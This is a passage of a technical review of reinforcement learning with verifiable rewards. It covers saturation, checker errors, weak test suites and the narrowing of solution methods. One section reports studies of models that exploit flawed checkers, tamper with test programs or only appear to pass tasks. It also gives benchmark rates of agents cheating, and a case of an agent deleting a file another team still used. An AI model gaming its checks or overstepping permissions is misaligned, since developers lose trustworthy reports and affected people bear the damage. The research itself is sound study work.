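This is nearly the opposite of BBG, which gives the most weight to problems with no observed success. Both approaches could still work if training on easy problems makes the model forget rare solutions to hard ones. BBG would shift weight away from the easy problems that cause the forgetting, and Zhou's penalty would limit how much the model forgets when it trains on them.

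Over three runs on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Zhou reports a pass@1 of 29.0 percent and a pass@256 of 73.0 percent, compared with 25.1 and 68.3 percent for GRPO. The evidence is weak, however, both because of the scores that match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal and because the paper gives conflicting counts of the problems that GRPO made unsolvable. It reports an average of 654 such problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible if both figures describe the same 3,000 problems.

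### Controlling the entropy curve

Li and colleagues control entropy directly by choosing which answers to include in each update. Their method, Entrocraft, compares the batch's entropy with a target range. It drops the answers with positive advantages if entropy is too low, drops those with negative advantages if entropy is too high, and keeps all the answers if entropy is within the range.

Saturation makes entropy harder to raise, because the method relies on negative advantages to raise it, and a problem the model nearly always solves supplies few of them. With a constant entropy target, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 training samples and performance dropped. Li and colleagues got the best results by steadily lowering the target, from a range of 0.6 to 0.7 at the start to 0.1 to 0.2 at the end. The lower target means the method needs fewer updates that raise entropy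 late in training, when wrong answers are scarce.

When trained with Entrocraft, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.5 percent for single answers and 78.2 percent for pass@32, compared with 47.2 and 74.0 percent with GRPO. In a longer run, GRPO's single-answer score on AIME 2025 was 9.9 percent after 100,000 samples and 9.4 percent after 400,000. With Entrocraft, it rose from 13.1 to 16.2 percent.

Li and colleagues describe Entrocraft's pass@32 on AIME 2025 as 50 percent higher than the baseline's, but their main results show an increase from 40.0 to 46.7 percent, or two more problems solved out of 30. Those results don't include the untrained model, so they can't show whether Entrocraft prevents the drop in pass@k at large k.

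### When to care about pass@1 and when about pass@k

Pass@1 matters to a user who receives one answer and has no good way to check it. Barakat and colleagues add that it still matters in systems that can retry, because time and money limit the number of attempts and some questions have no reliable checker.

For a user with a good checker, pass@k matters more, with k set to the number of attempts the user can generate and check. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, GRPO did better with one attempt, GRPO and BBG were practically tied with two, and BBG did better with four. Such a user might therefore prefer BBG even when drawing only four answers rather than 256.

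Pass@k also matters to a developer who plans further training, but pass@1 is usually the better target for the final stage before release to users who see one answer. *What Broke & Why* advises researchers to choose the measure that fits their claim and to state which one they chose. It also warns against citing an improvement in pass@64 to defend a model trained for reliability.

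## Weak tests and checker errors near the ceiling

Pass@1, pass@k and the filters that remove solved problems all depend on the checker, which can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong program or a badly reasoned solution (a false pass), or reject a right answer (a false failure). Both errors matter more as the pass rate approaches 100 percent, because few real failures are left to outweigh them.

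### What a recorded pass rate measures

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the checker rejects a share n of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. The recorded pass rate is then

a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f

A model that is right 80 percent of the time scores 90 percent if the checker accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. If the checker instead rejects 2 percent of right answers at random, even a perfect model scores 98 percent.

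False failures are a small nuisance at ordinary accuracies, but near the ceiling they can outnumber genuine failures. Take a model with a true accuracy of 99 percent and a checker that rejects 2 percent of right answers and all wrong ones. Of 10,000 answers, 9,900 are right, and the checker rejects 198 of them along with the 100 wrong ones. Two thirds of the 298 recorded failures are therefore checker errors. The same checker gives these results at other accuracies:

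| True accuracy | Wrong answers | Right answers rejected | Share of recorded failures that are checker errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 160 | 7% |
| 95% | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 99% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

Real checkers can be worse than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors, including an audit that found 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. But false failures may be rarer on easy problems. A language model that judged answers without a reference solution rejected 49 percent of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. At a rejection rate of 0.6 percent, checker errors would make up 37 percent of the failures in the 99 percent row.

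#### Effect on the update

False failures also create groups that look informative. With a true accuracy of 99 percent and a perfect checker, 7.7 percent of groups of eight contain a failure. If the checker rejects 2 percent of right answers at random, the share with a recorded failure rises to 21.5 percent, and all eight answers are actually right in nearly two thirds of those groups. Dynamic sampling keeps these groups, and GRPO gives a single rejected answer a very large negative advantage.

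Random errors do not change the average direction of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) bases its analysis on the quantity

J = true-pass rate − false-pass rate

where the true-pass rate is the share of right answers the checker accepts and the false-pass rate is the share of wrong ones it accepts. If J is positive, training still moves the model towards right answers, usually more slowly. If J is zero or negative, more computing power doesn't help. In the example J is 0.98, so without division by the standard deviation the average update is only 2 percent smaller than with a perfect checker. The noise is the larger problem, because the true gradient on a saturated problem is already tiny.

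This may be why less accurate models tolerate so many reward errors in experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions. Their model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent when the rewards were correct. A model that starts at 4.8 percent has plenty of genuine signal to learn from, but very little remains at 99 percent.

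The distribution of checker errors matters as much as their number. If the checker rejects every right answer to 2 percent of the problems, and none elsewhere, two thirds of recorded failures are still errors. But every answer to those problems is then marked wrong, so their groups have no effect under GRPO. Real checkers probably fall between this case and one where errors are independent across answers. One study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight, though the shared difficulty of a problem may explain part of it.

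False failures also affect methods that search for rare mistakes. If Kim and colleagues' failure-prefix method cuts a prefix from a correct answer that the checker rejected, that prefix is a good start to a solution. The model will probably complete it correctly almost every time, so the problem stays saturated.

### Checker errors in mathematics

Rule-based checkers, which match a final answer against a reference, rarely accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99 percent of the answers these checkers accept on maths problems are right. But the checkers accept only 86 to 93 percent of right answers on average, and only 35 to 58 percent on general science questions.

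#### Format mismatches

Most false failures come from differences in notation, such as 1/2 versus 0.5. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half the cases. The pass rate at which a model appears to level off can therefore depend on the checker's settings.

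Models can learn to avoid some of these errors. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi cite, models learned to put the final answer in the marked box the checker expected, and one began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. A rising pass rate can therefore reflect better formatting, and the false-failure rate late in training may be lower than an audit of the starting model would suggest.

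A second check can recover some correct answers that were wrongly rejected. TinyV, another method in the survey, runs a small language model only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. It improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6 percent. The added time should shrink as the model being trained approaches the ceiling, because the checker rejects fewer answers. The small model can also pass wrong answers, and according to the survey, the TinyV paper doesn't report how often this happens.

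#### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and rewards the model for matching the mistake. When only one answer in a group of eight matches the wrong reference, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38, including any correct ones.

Saturation makes problems with wrong reference answers more influential. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training problems have wrong reference answers, and the model gives those answers in 10 percent of its attempts. With eight attempts per problem, about 11 of the 20 produce a mixed group, with both passes and failures. When the model solves the other 980 problems half the time, almost all of them produce mixed groups, and the faulty problems account for about 1 percent of all mixed groups. When its pass rate on the sound problems reaches 99 percent, only about 76 of them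 produce mixed groups, and the faulty problems account for 13 percent.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given, which made the errors easy to reproduce. Replacing 10 percent of the references lowered average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The trained model's pass@k also fell below the base model's for every k above 1. Most accidental errors in an answer key are probably harder to reproduce than these, so they should do less damage.

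#### Right answers from faulty reasoning

An answer matcher also accepts a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, as in the example from Yue and colleagues. Whether this counts as a false pass depends on what the developer wants to teach. If six of eight solutions are sound and two reach the right number by luck, all eight earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favour the sound ones.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) discusses CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It cites work by Wen and colleagues in which such measures appeared to show more clearly than ordinary pass@k that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. This suggests that training often improves the reasoning even though the checker checks only the answer. Jia and colleagues saw no such effect on image questions, where ordinary RLVR left the share of well-supported correct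 answers unchanged. In either case, any indirect pressure on the reasoning ends once every final answer is right.

### How a test suite saturates before the program is right

Code checkers usually err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong programs. A test suite is a list of inputs Iᵢ with expected outputs Oᵢ. The standard reward is all-or-nothing, and *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) defines it for a program C as

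R(C) = 1 if C(Iᵢ) = Oᵢ for every test i, and 0 otherwise

Stronger tests can restore the learning signal on a task that only appears solved. Suppose the task is to compute the average of a list, and none of the three tests uses an empty list. Eight sampled programs all pass, but three of them would crash on an empty list. The recorded pass rate is 100 percent, although only 62.5 percent of the programs are correct. Every advantage is zero, so the model can't learn from this task to handle empty lists. Adding a test with an empty list gives each of the five correct programs an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three an advantage of −1.29.

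Widely used test suites have had these gaps. HumanEval, the problem set from the Codex paper, originally had few tests per problem. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, measured pass@k fell by up to 19 to 29 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per task, and the extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105.

#### Rewarding each test separately

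A developer can also reward the share of tests a program passes. This helps most on hard tasks, where an all-or-nothing reward gives eight failed programs 0 each. With 20 tests, programs that pass 12 and 17 of them earn 0.60 and 0.85, so GRPO can favour the better one. But a program can also earn partial credit without attempting to solve the task. If 12 of the 20 tests expect the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" earns 0.60.

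Near the ceiling, rewarding programs for each test they pass differs little from an all-or-nothing reward. If all eight programs pass every test, they all get the same reward. If seven pass all 20 tests and one passes 19, GRPO's rescaling gives the weaker program an advantage of −2.65, the same as under an all-or-nothing reward.

Per-test rewards limit the damage from an incorrect test. If one test out of 20 is wrong, an all-or-nothing checker rejects every correct program, whereas a per-test reward still gives those programs 0.95. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) uses a stepwise version of this reward because its tests are generated automatically and some are inevitably wrong. The method chooses tests by running them on a collection of faulty programs and recording which programs each test catches. It then groups tests that catch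 the same programs and selects a set that covers many kinds of error.

### Training on one suite and scoring on a stronger one

Developers can't tell from a recorded pass rate how many of the passes are false. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during ordinary training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. Developers need outside evidence, such as an audit of accepted answers or a stronger test suite that they don't use for rewards.

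Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the most carefully controlled comparison. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using groups of eight for 400 steps. The reward used either the original MBPP tests or only the extra MBPP+ tests, with five random seeds for each and all other settings the same. Zhang then scored every model on 292 other tasks with the stronger tests.

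The original, weaker tests inflated the measured progress but did little harm to the model's ability. They gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stronger tests did, but the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher on the held-out tasks, and the statistical analysis put the plausible gap at no more than 0.75 points. Both versions improved on the starting model by about two to three points on held-out MBPP tasks.

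One reason is that a false pass and a genuine pass in the same group earn the same reward, so GRPO reinforces both equally. Wrong code gains a clear advantage only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 11.9 percent of the groups with at least one pass. Even so, the share of false passes among rewarded programs didn't grow. It was near its long-run level within the first few steps, and the untrained model made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang also found no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models, though for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

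These results come from models far from the ceiling. Only about half of the training programs passed the stronger tests, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a weak suite is saturated and a stronger one is not.

Other comparisons found larger effects, but their designs make the cause less certain:

- *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added problems with weak tests to the training set of a reasoning model and saw test accuracy drop suddenly midway through training. The researchers suspect that the model learned to ignore unusual cases or to write programs that were too slow. Adding problems with incorrect or unverified tests instead made accuracy level off early. Both experiments changed the problems as well as the tests.
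- *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with either 16 generated tests or 16 of the original public tests per problem. On LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the generated tests led to more sustained gains on medium and hard problems. The two runs also used different software to execute the programs, which may account for some of the difference.
- *CodeContests+* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with test suites of different quality, giving +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. Better tests led to better LiveCodeBench scores, averaged over 15 answers per problem.

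The conflict between Zhang's result and the sudden drop in *AceReason-Nemotron* remains unresolved. *AceReason-Nemotron* used larger models and harder competition problems, where a slow or careless solution may be much easier to find than a correct one. MBPP tasks are short, and most wrong solutions to them seem to be real attempts to solve the task.

#### Errors in the stronger suite

Stronger test suites can also contain errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the main model that were counted as false passes and found that only 48 percent were definitely wrong. In most of the other cases the extra tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of larger software tasks in which 61.9 percent of repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution. A developer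 who adds many generated tests to restore the learning signal on a saturated task may therefore get a signal that comes from false failures.

Zhang's results suggest that a small sample of programs drawn before training can be used to decide which tests to repair. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted the false passes, which are programs that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Tasks with more false passes in this sample also tended to have more during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes.

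### Whether saturation encourages exploitation

False passes often occur when a model tries to solve the task but makes a mistake that the tests miss. In other cases, the model exploits the checker by using a flaw in the tests, or in the program that runs them, to get the reward without solving the task. Exploits might appear because the model can't solve the task legitimately, because it already gets all the reward available from legitimate solutions, or because the tests are weak.

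#### When honest success is out of reach

Yao and colleagues' formula for the average update, η · π(v) · (r(v) − p), shows why difficulty should matter. Suppose an exploit makes up 1 percent of a model's answers and always earns the reward. The exploit's logit rises by 0.008η per update if the overall pass rate p is 0.2, but by only 0.0001η if p is 0.99, because nearly every other answer earns the reward too. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the ratio between the two increases from 80 to about 20.

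Controlled experiments fit this account. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi built flaws into the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. They report that the damage depended on how often the model initially triggered a flaw and how much doing so raised its chance of reward, and that the checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One flaw cut true accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent, while the model never exploited another that worked only half the time.

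Experiments that vary the difficulty directly also support the account. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that the model came to exploit the tests in every run on hard coding problems, but in only 60 percent of runs on easier ones, and later in training. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast GPU programs, reports frequent exploits with a weaker model. It explains that exploits may have been the only answers to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforced them strongly. A stronger model reduced the problem but still did only the easy part of some tasks.

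The pattern also appears in models that have already been trained. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models could cheat, and software could detect when they did. In most combinations of model and puzzle, cheating became more common as the puzzle got harder. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how the models learned to cheat.

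#### When the honest reward is exhausted

On a single saturated problem, an exploit adds almost nothing to a model's reward, because an honest solution already earns the maximum of 1. But if the algorithm also rewards brevity, a shortcut that is shorter than an honest solution becomes more likely.

Saturation could also encourage exploits across a whole training set. As rewards on ordinary tasks become unanimous, tasks with faulty tests make up more of the remaining mixed groups, just as problems with wrong reference answers do. If some of those tasks are impossible to solve honestly, an exploit may be the only answer that earns a reward. This risk is plausible, but it requires most tasks to be saturated while a few remain hard, so it isn't evidence that easy success itself leads to cheating.

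An experiment by Helff and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, comes closest to the predicted sequence. The models had to find general rules in logic puzzles, but the checker tested only their answers for individual cases. From about step 250, the recorded reward kept rising while the true reward stalled, because the models listed individual answers instead of finding a rule. However, the true reward was still well below its maximum, and the shortcut was common on hard tasks, so the models had probably reached the limit of what they could solve without it. That fits the first explanation at least as well.

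#### Whenever tests are weak

Some models cheat without much pressure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before the agents had seen any other submissions, 33 percent of them cheated. The instruction may have encouraged this by defining success as passing the tests.

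But weak tests alone are not enough for models to learn to exploit them. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, described in the survey, eight models could tamper with the program that tested them, and only two learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning alone. Zhang's models didn't come to rely more on false passes either. The model has to be able to find the flaw, and exploiting it has to earn clearly more reward than honest attempts do.

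The evidence therefore favours difficulty as a cause of exploits, with weak tests as a necessary condition. It doesn't rule out an effect of saturation, because starting pass rates in Wong and colleagues' experiment were only 20 to 49 percent, and none of these studies trained models until they solved nearly all tasks honestly where the tests were exploitable. A direct experiment would be to train the same model on such tasks from different starting pass rates, including rates near 100 percent, and count exploits using hidden tests.

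### Cheating rates in current models

Leading models differ greatly in how often they cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on ordinary tasks that agents could complete dishonestly. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

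Besides exploiting weak tests, the measure covers agents that overstep their permissions or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Automated detection may also miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a separate set of evaluations in which a language model reviewed each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer can overlook instances.

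Gray Swan's figures do not isolate saturation as a cause. The models differ in size, training data, checkers and safety training, and the comparison doesn't vary how many training problems each model had already solved. Even among Google's models, the rate was 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Any of the differences between the models could explain this variation.

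## Whether saturated training gives narrow or brittle solutions

Training on problems a model already solves might make its solutions narrow, so that it reaches correct answers by fewer methods, or brittle, so that its answers fail when someone changes the problem, the opening steps or the tests. Either problem can occur without the other. A model that knows only one method for quadratic equations has narrow solutions, but they aren't brittle if the method works on every quadratic equation. Another model might know five methods but misapply them all when a question contains an irrelevant sentence.

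Most of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after RLVR. These comparisons can show that RLVR narrows solutions, but not that saturation is the cause, because training usually covers problems of many difficulties.

### An experiment that would isolate saturation

To isolate the effect of saturation, a researcher could train copies of one model for the same number of updates on problem sets that match in topic and size and differ only in pass rate, for example 0.5 and 0.97. The researcher would then count the different methods in an equal number of correct answers from each copy, and test each copy on altered problems.

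Even with the same number of updates, the copy trained on easy problems might keep more methods under GRPO simply because it changed less. With groups of eight, 99 percent of groups are mixed at a pass rate of 0.5, but only 22 percent are at 0.97. A second comparison should therefore match the number of mixed groups, which takes about 4.6 times as many rollouts at 0.97. The researcher would also have to keep replacing problems, because training raises their pass rates.

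Three studies come close to testing this, but they measured success rates, not how the models solved the problems. In the bucket experiment by Yuan and colleagues, easier training problems tended to lower pass@256 more, but the signed rewards affected training even on groups where every answer was correct. Kim and colleagues trained the same model with the same settings on either 2,147 saturated problems or 2,147 medium-difficulty ones, but the two sets came from different collections. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the easiest quarter of the problems.

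### Counting solution methods

The most exact counts come from Countdown, the puzzle of combining three or four numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, sampled 320 answers per problem and measured what share of the valid solutions appeared at least once. They treated reordered sums and products as the same solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and also tested a public series of checkpoints from a GRPO run:

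| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

After step 50 of the PPO run, the model gave more correct answers but fewer distinct ones. On average, about 16 of the 320 answers per problem were correct at step 50, and about 91 were correct at step 275. The share of solutions found also halved on problems that the model solved at every checkpoint, so the decline doesn't come only from problems it could no longer solve.

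Training widened the range of solutions before narrowing it. The untrained model found few solutions because less than 3 percent of its answers had a valid format. Most of the narrowing happened between steps 50 and 150, while average pass@1 was still below a third. Some problems may have been saturated by then, but the training as a whole was not.

The model could still complete many of the solutions it had stopped giving. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. When they supplied an opening that the PPO model rarely chose, it completed a valid solution with that opening 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when the opening was not supplied. The step-50 checkpoint succeeded only 11.3 percent of the time with the opening supplied. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing solutions it now rarely started. Partly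 restoring the step-50 weights in the later layers raised the share of solutions found by 37 percent without lowering pass@1.

#### Methods in ordinary maths and code

For ordinary problems nobody can list every solution, so researchers classify sampled answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before and after training. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same key idea, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic.

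The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, a drop of 0.58 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78. It fell on all six benchmarks, with the largest drops on the coding ones. On one coding question, the untrained model used three strategies, while all 16 answers from the trained model used binary search. The count includes strategies that led to wrong answers, so some of the drop may come from the model abandoning methods that don't work.

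The trained model also used strategies that the untrained model hadn't shown, in 487 of its 3,840 answers (12.7 percent). Many of these strategies may have been rare in the untrained model rather than new, since a strategy it uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

Other studies also find that RLVR concentrates a model's reasoning, though not on a single method. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a useful kind of narrowing, in which the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates became more common after RLVR and less effective ones became rarer. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped answers to 50 training problems by their logical structure and found that the answers converged on a small set of structures. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), RLVR concentrated the mix of mathematical heuristics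 in a model's solutions, but several of the trained models still covered 87 to 95 percent of their base models' range.

Narrowing also depends on the training method. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) trained a model with a reward for novelty, and a judge found that its correct solutions to the same problem were more likely to use different approaches after training. The paper describes this comparison as exploratory because it included only 25 pairs of correct solutions before training and 51 after. Zhou and Li found that a model given supervised training kept more than twice the solution coverage. In a pipeline that combined supervised training, preference training and RLVR, pass@1 rose while the variety of first calculations was maintained.

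#### Why entropy and pass@k are indirect evidence

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model has one method for it or ten, so it misses any narrowing on problems that stay solved. In Zhou and Li's GRPO checkpoints, pass@256 fell by 17 percent, while the share of solutions found fell by 43 percent. Pass@k can also fall because the model has become worse at carrying out a method it still uses.

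Entropy has a different weakness, because it changes with wording and mistakes as well as methods. The untrained Countdown model's output was varied, but nearly all of it was invalid, and the model found fewer solutions than it did at the end of training. To measure the variety of methods, researchers need to compare correct answers, preferably in equal numbers.

### The theory of sharpening and collapse

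Fan and colleagues distinguish moderate sharpening, where training makes every correct type of answer more likely or leaves it as likely as before, from over-sharpening, where at least one correct type becomes less likely. They argue that over-sharpening comes from sampling too few answers.

Their analysis uses an objective with a KL penalty of strength β. If training could average over all possible answers, every correct type would gain by the same factor. In practice it sees only G answers. If type i appears Nᵢ times with advantage Aᵢ, the policy that best fits the group is

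π̂(i) = π(i) · exp(NᵢAᵢ / βG) / Z

where π(i) is the type's original probability and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A type that doesn't appear has an exponent of zero, so its probability is just divided by Z. If Z is above 1, every type missing from the sample becomes less likely, even if it is correct.

Suppose a model uses correct method A 60 percent of the time and correct method B 10 percent of the time, and is wrong the other 30 percent. In a group of eight with six A's and two wrong answers, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. With β set to 1 for simplicity, Z is 1.22. Method A then rises from 60 to 76 percent and wrong answers fall from 30 to 16 percent, but B also falls, from 10 to 8 percent. A single training step goes only part of the way towards these values.

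For rewards of 0 and 1, Fan and colleagues' lower bound on Z simplifies to

Z ≥ 1 + σΔ/β

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Δ is the probability of the least likely correct type in the sample minus that of the most likely wrong type. A positive Δ, which is typical of a model that already does well on the problem, guarantees that Z is above 1. But σ shrinks as the pass rate approaches 1, and when all eight answers are correct, GRPO's advantages are zero and Z is exactly 1. The theory therefore predicts that GRPO suppresses rare methods while the model is becoming reliable, then stops doing so on that problem once it is fully saturated.

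#### A classifier with two correct labels

To demonstrate the collapse, Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a single input, a Persian cat, and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". The classifier always ended up using only one label, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Collapse was fastest with raw rewards, which keep reinforcing answers in all-correct groups, and slowest with GRPO's normalized advantages. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran a similar test with three correct outputs, and probability concentrated on the one the model initially preferred.

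Training on the Persian cat also made the classifier worse at recognizing a Siamese cat, especially when the two inputs were similar. This shows that narrowing on one problem can cause errors on another. But the classifier never trained on Siamese cats, so nothing corrected the errors, whereas real training sets contain many related problems.

#### Results in language models

Fan and colleagues then trained three Qwen3 models on DeepScaleR's maths problems. To protect rare solutions, they multiplied the advantage of each correct answer by the number of wrong answers in its group. In a group of eight, this multiplies a lone correct answer's advantage by seven but changes nothing when seven answers are correct. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the method raised average pass@8 over six benchmarks to 78.8 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the best alternative.

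Removing the easiest quarter of the problems is a more direct test of whether easy problems do harm, and it made little difference. On the 8-billion-parameter model, pass@8 rose from 91.4 to 92.1 percent on MATH-500 and from 56.9 to 57.3 percent on OlympiadBench. Average accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.4 points. These small gains suggest that the easy problems did little harm, although success rates over eight attempts don't measure whether the models kept more methods.

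### Altered problems and unfamiliar domains

Brittleness is easiest to see when a small change to a solved problem makes the model fail. MATH-Perturb can test for this because it includes competition problems in their original form, with simple changes, and with changes that make them harder. *SHAPE of Thinking* uses this benchmark to study the heuristics in successful solutions. To test the effect of saturation, a researcher would need to compare how models trained on saturated problems and models trained on harder ones score on the altered versions.

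In their head-to-head study, Yang and colleagues reworded solved training problems or added irrelevant information to them. If these changes had made the models fail much more often, they should have restored much of the learning signal. But neither change did consistently better than ordinary GRPO. This is weak, indirect evidence against brittleness, since the changes may have been too mild to matter.

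#### Why narrow solutions could become brittle

*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how having only one strategy can limit a model. It used synthetic algebra problems of two kinds, one suited to forward reasoning and the other to backward reasoning. Models received supervised training in forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture, then reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models with a single strategy improved on the problems that suited it and hardly at all on the others, while the model that knew both learned to choose between the two strategies. Supervised training made these models narrow, so the experiment shows an effect of narrowness, not of saturation.

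*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem in two model families. RLVR improved performance on the current task but made some behaviours needed for a later task too rare to sample, so a developer who then changed the task would have few examples of them to reinforce.

#### Transfer to other subjects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found no consistent effect on unfamiliar subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not help on every task.

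RLVR widened what Qwen could solve on BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task that the model rarely solved before training. Training on mathematics alone raised its pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. The researchers attribute such differences to the strategies that training favours. Performance improves when those strategies suit the new task, but the model appears to have forgotten the task when none of them works. Supervised training on a larger model's solutions caused broader losses, so forgetting isn't specific to RLVR.

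These training sets weren't selected for high pass rates. Yang and colleagues, however, trained only on solved maths problems. Ordinary GRPO lowered their 4-billion-parameter model's average on the four non-maths benchmarks by about 2 points, almost entirely because of a drop on GPQA. The smaller model's non-maths average fell by only 0.3 points. There was no matching run on harder problems, so the losses can't be attributed to saturation.

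### Recovering from a wrong start

Kim and colleagues tested another kind of robustness by giving models the beginning of a solution and measuring how often they finished correctly. They compared the base model, one trained on saturated problems, one trained on medium-difficulty problems, and two trained from failure prefixes, which are the beginnings of wrong answers. One of these two used prefixes with a pass rate near 0.5, and the other used the first half of each wrong answer.

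The test used 131 MATH-500 questions to which every model had given at least one right and one wrong answer in 32 attempts. For each question, the researchers took one of the model's own wrong answers, cut it at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each point. They then did the same with a correct answer. With 30 percent of an answer supplied, accuracy was as follows:

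| Training | From the question | After a wrong start | After a right start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Saturated problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, pass rate near 0.5 | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, fixed cut | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Starting from an incorrect prefix lowered the base model's accuracy by 12.0 points, but the failure-prefix models' accuracy by only 6.5 and 3.3 points. The medium-difficulty model lost 16.9 points, even though it was about as accurate as the failure-prefix models when it started from the question. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why the failure-prefix models recovered better. They also kept their advantage at the other prefix lengths.

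The improvement came with a loss in the ability to follow correct steps. Starting from a correct partial solution raised the base model's accuracy by 20.0 points, but raised the failure-prefix models' accuracy by only about 12. With that help they scored about five points below the base model, although without it they scored about three points above. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, and their overall benchmark scores support that view, since users normally give a model only the question. The loss would matter more in a system where a model continues work that is usually correct. Training only on wrong beginnings may make a model less likely to follow any beginning, and mixing in correct ones might reduce this effect.

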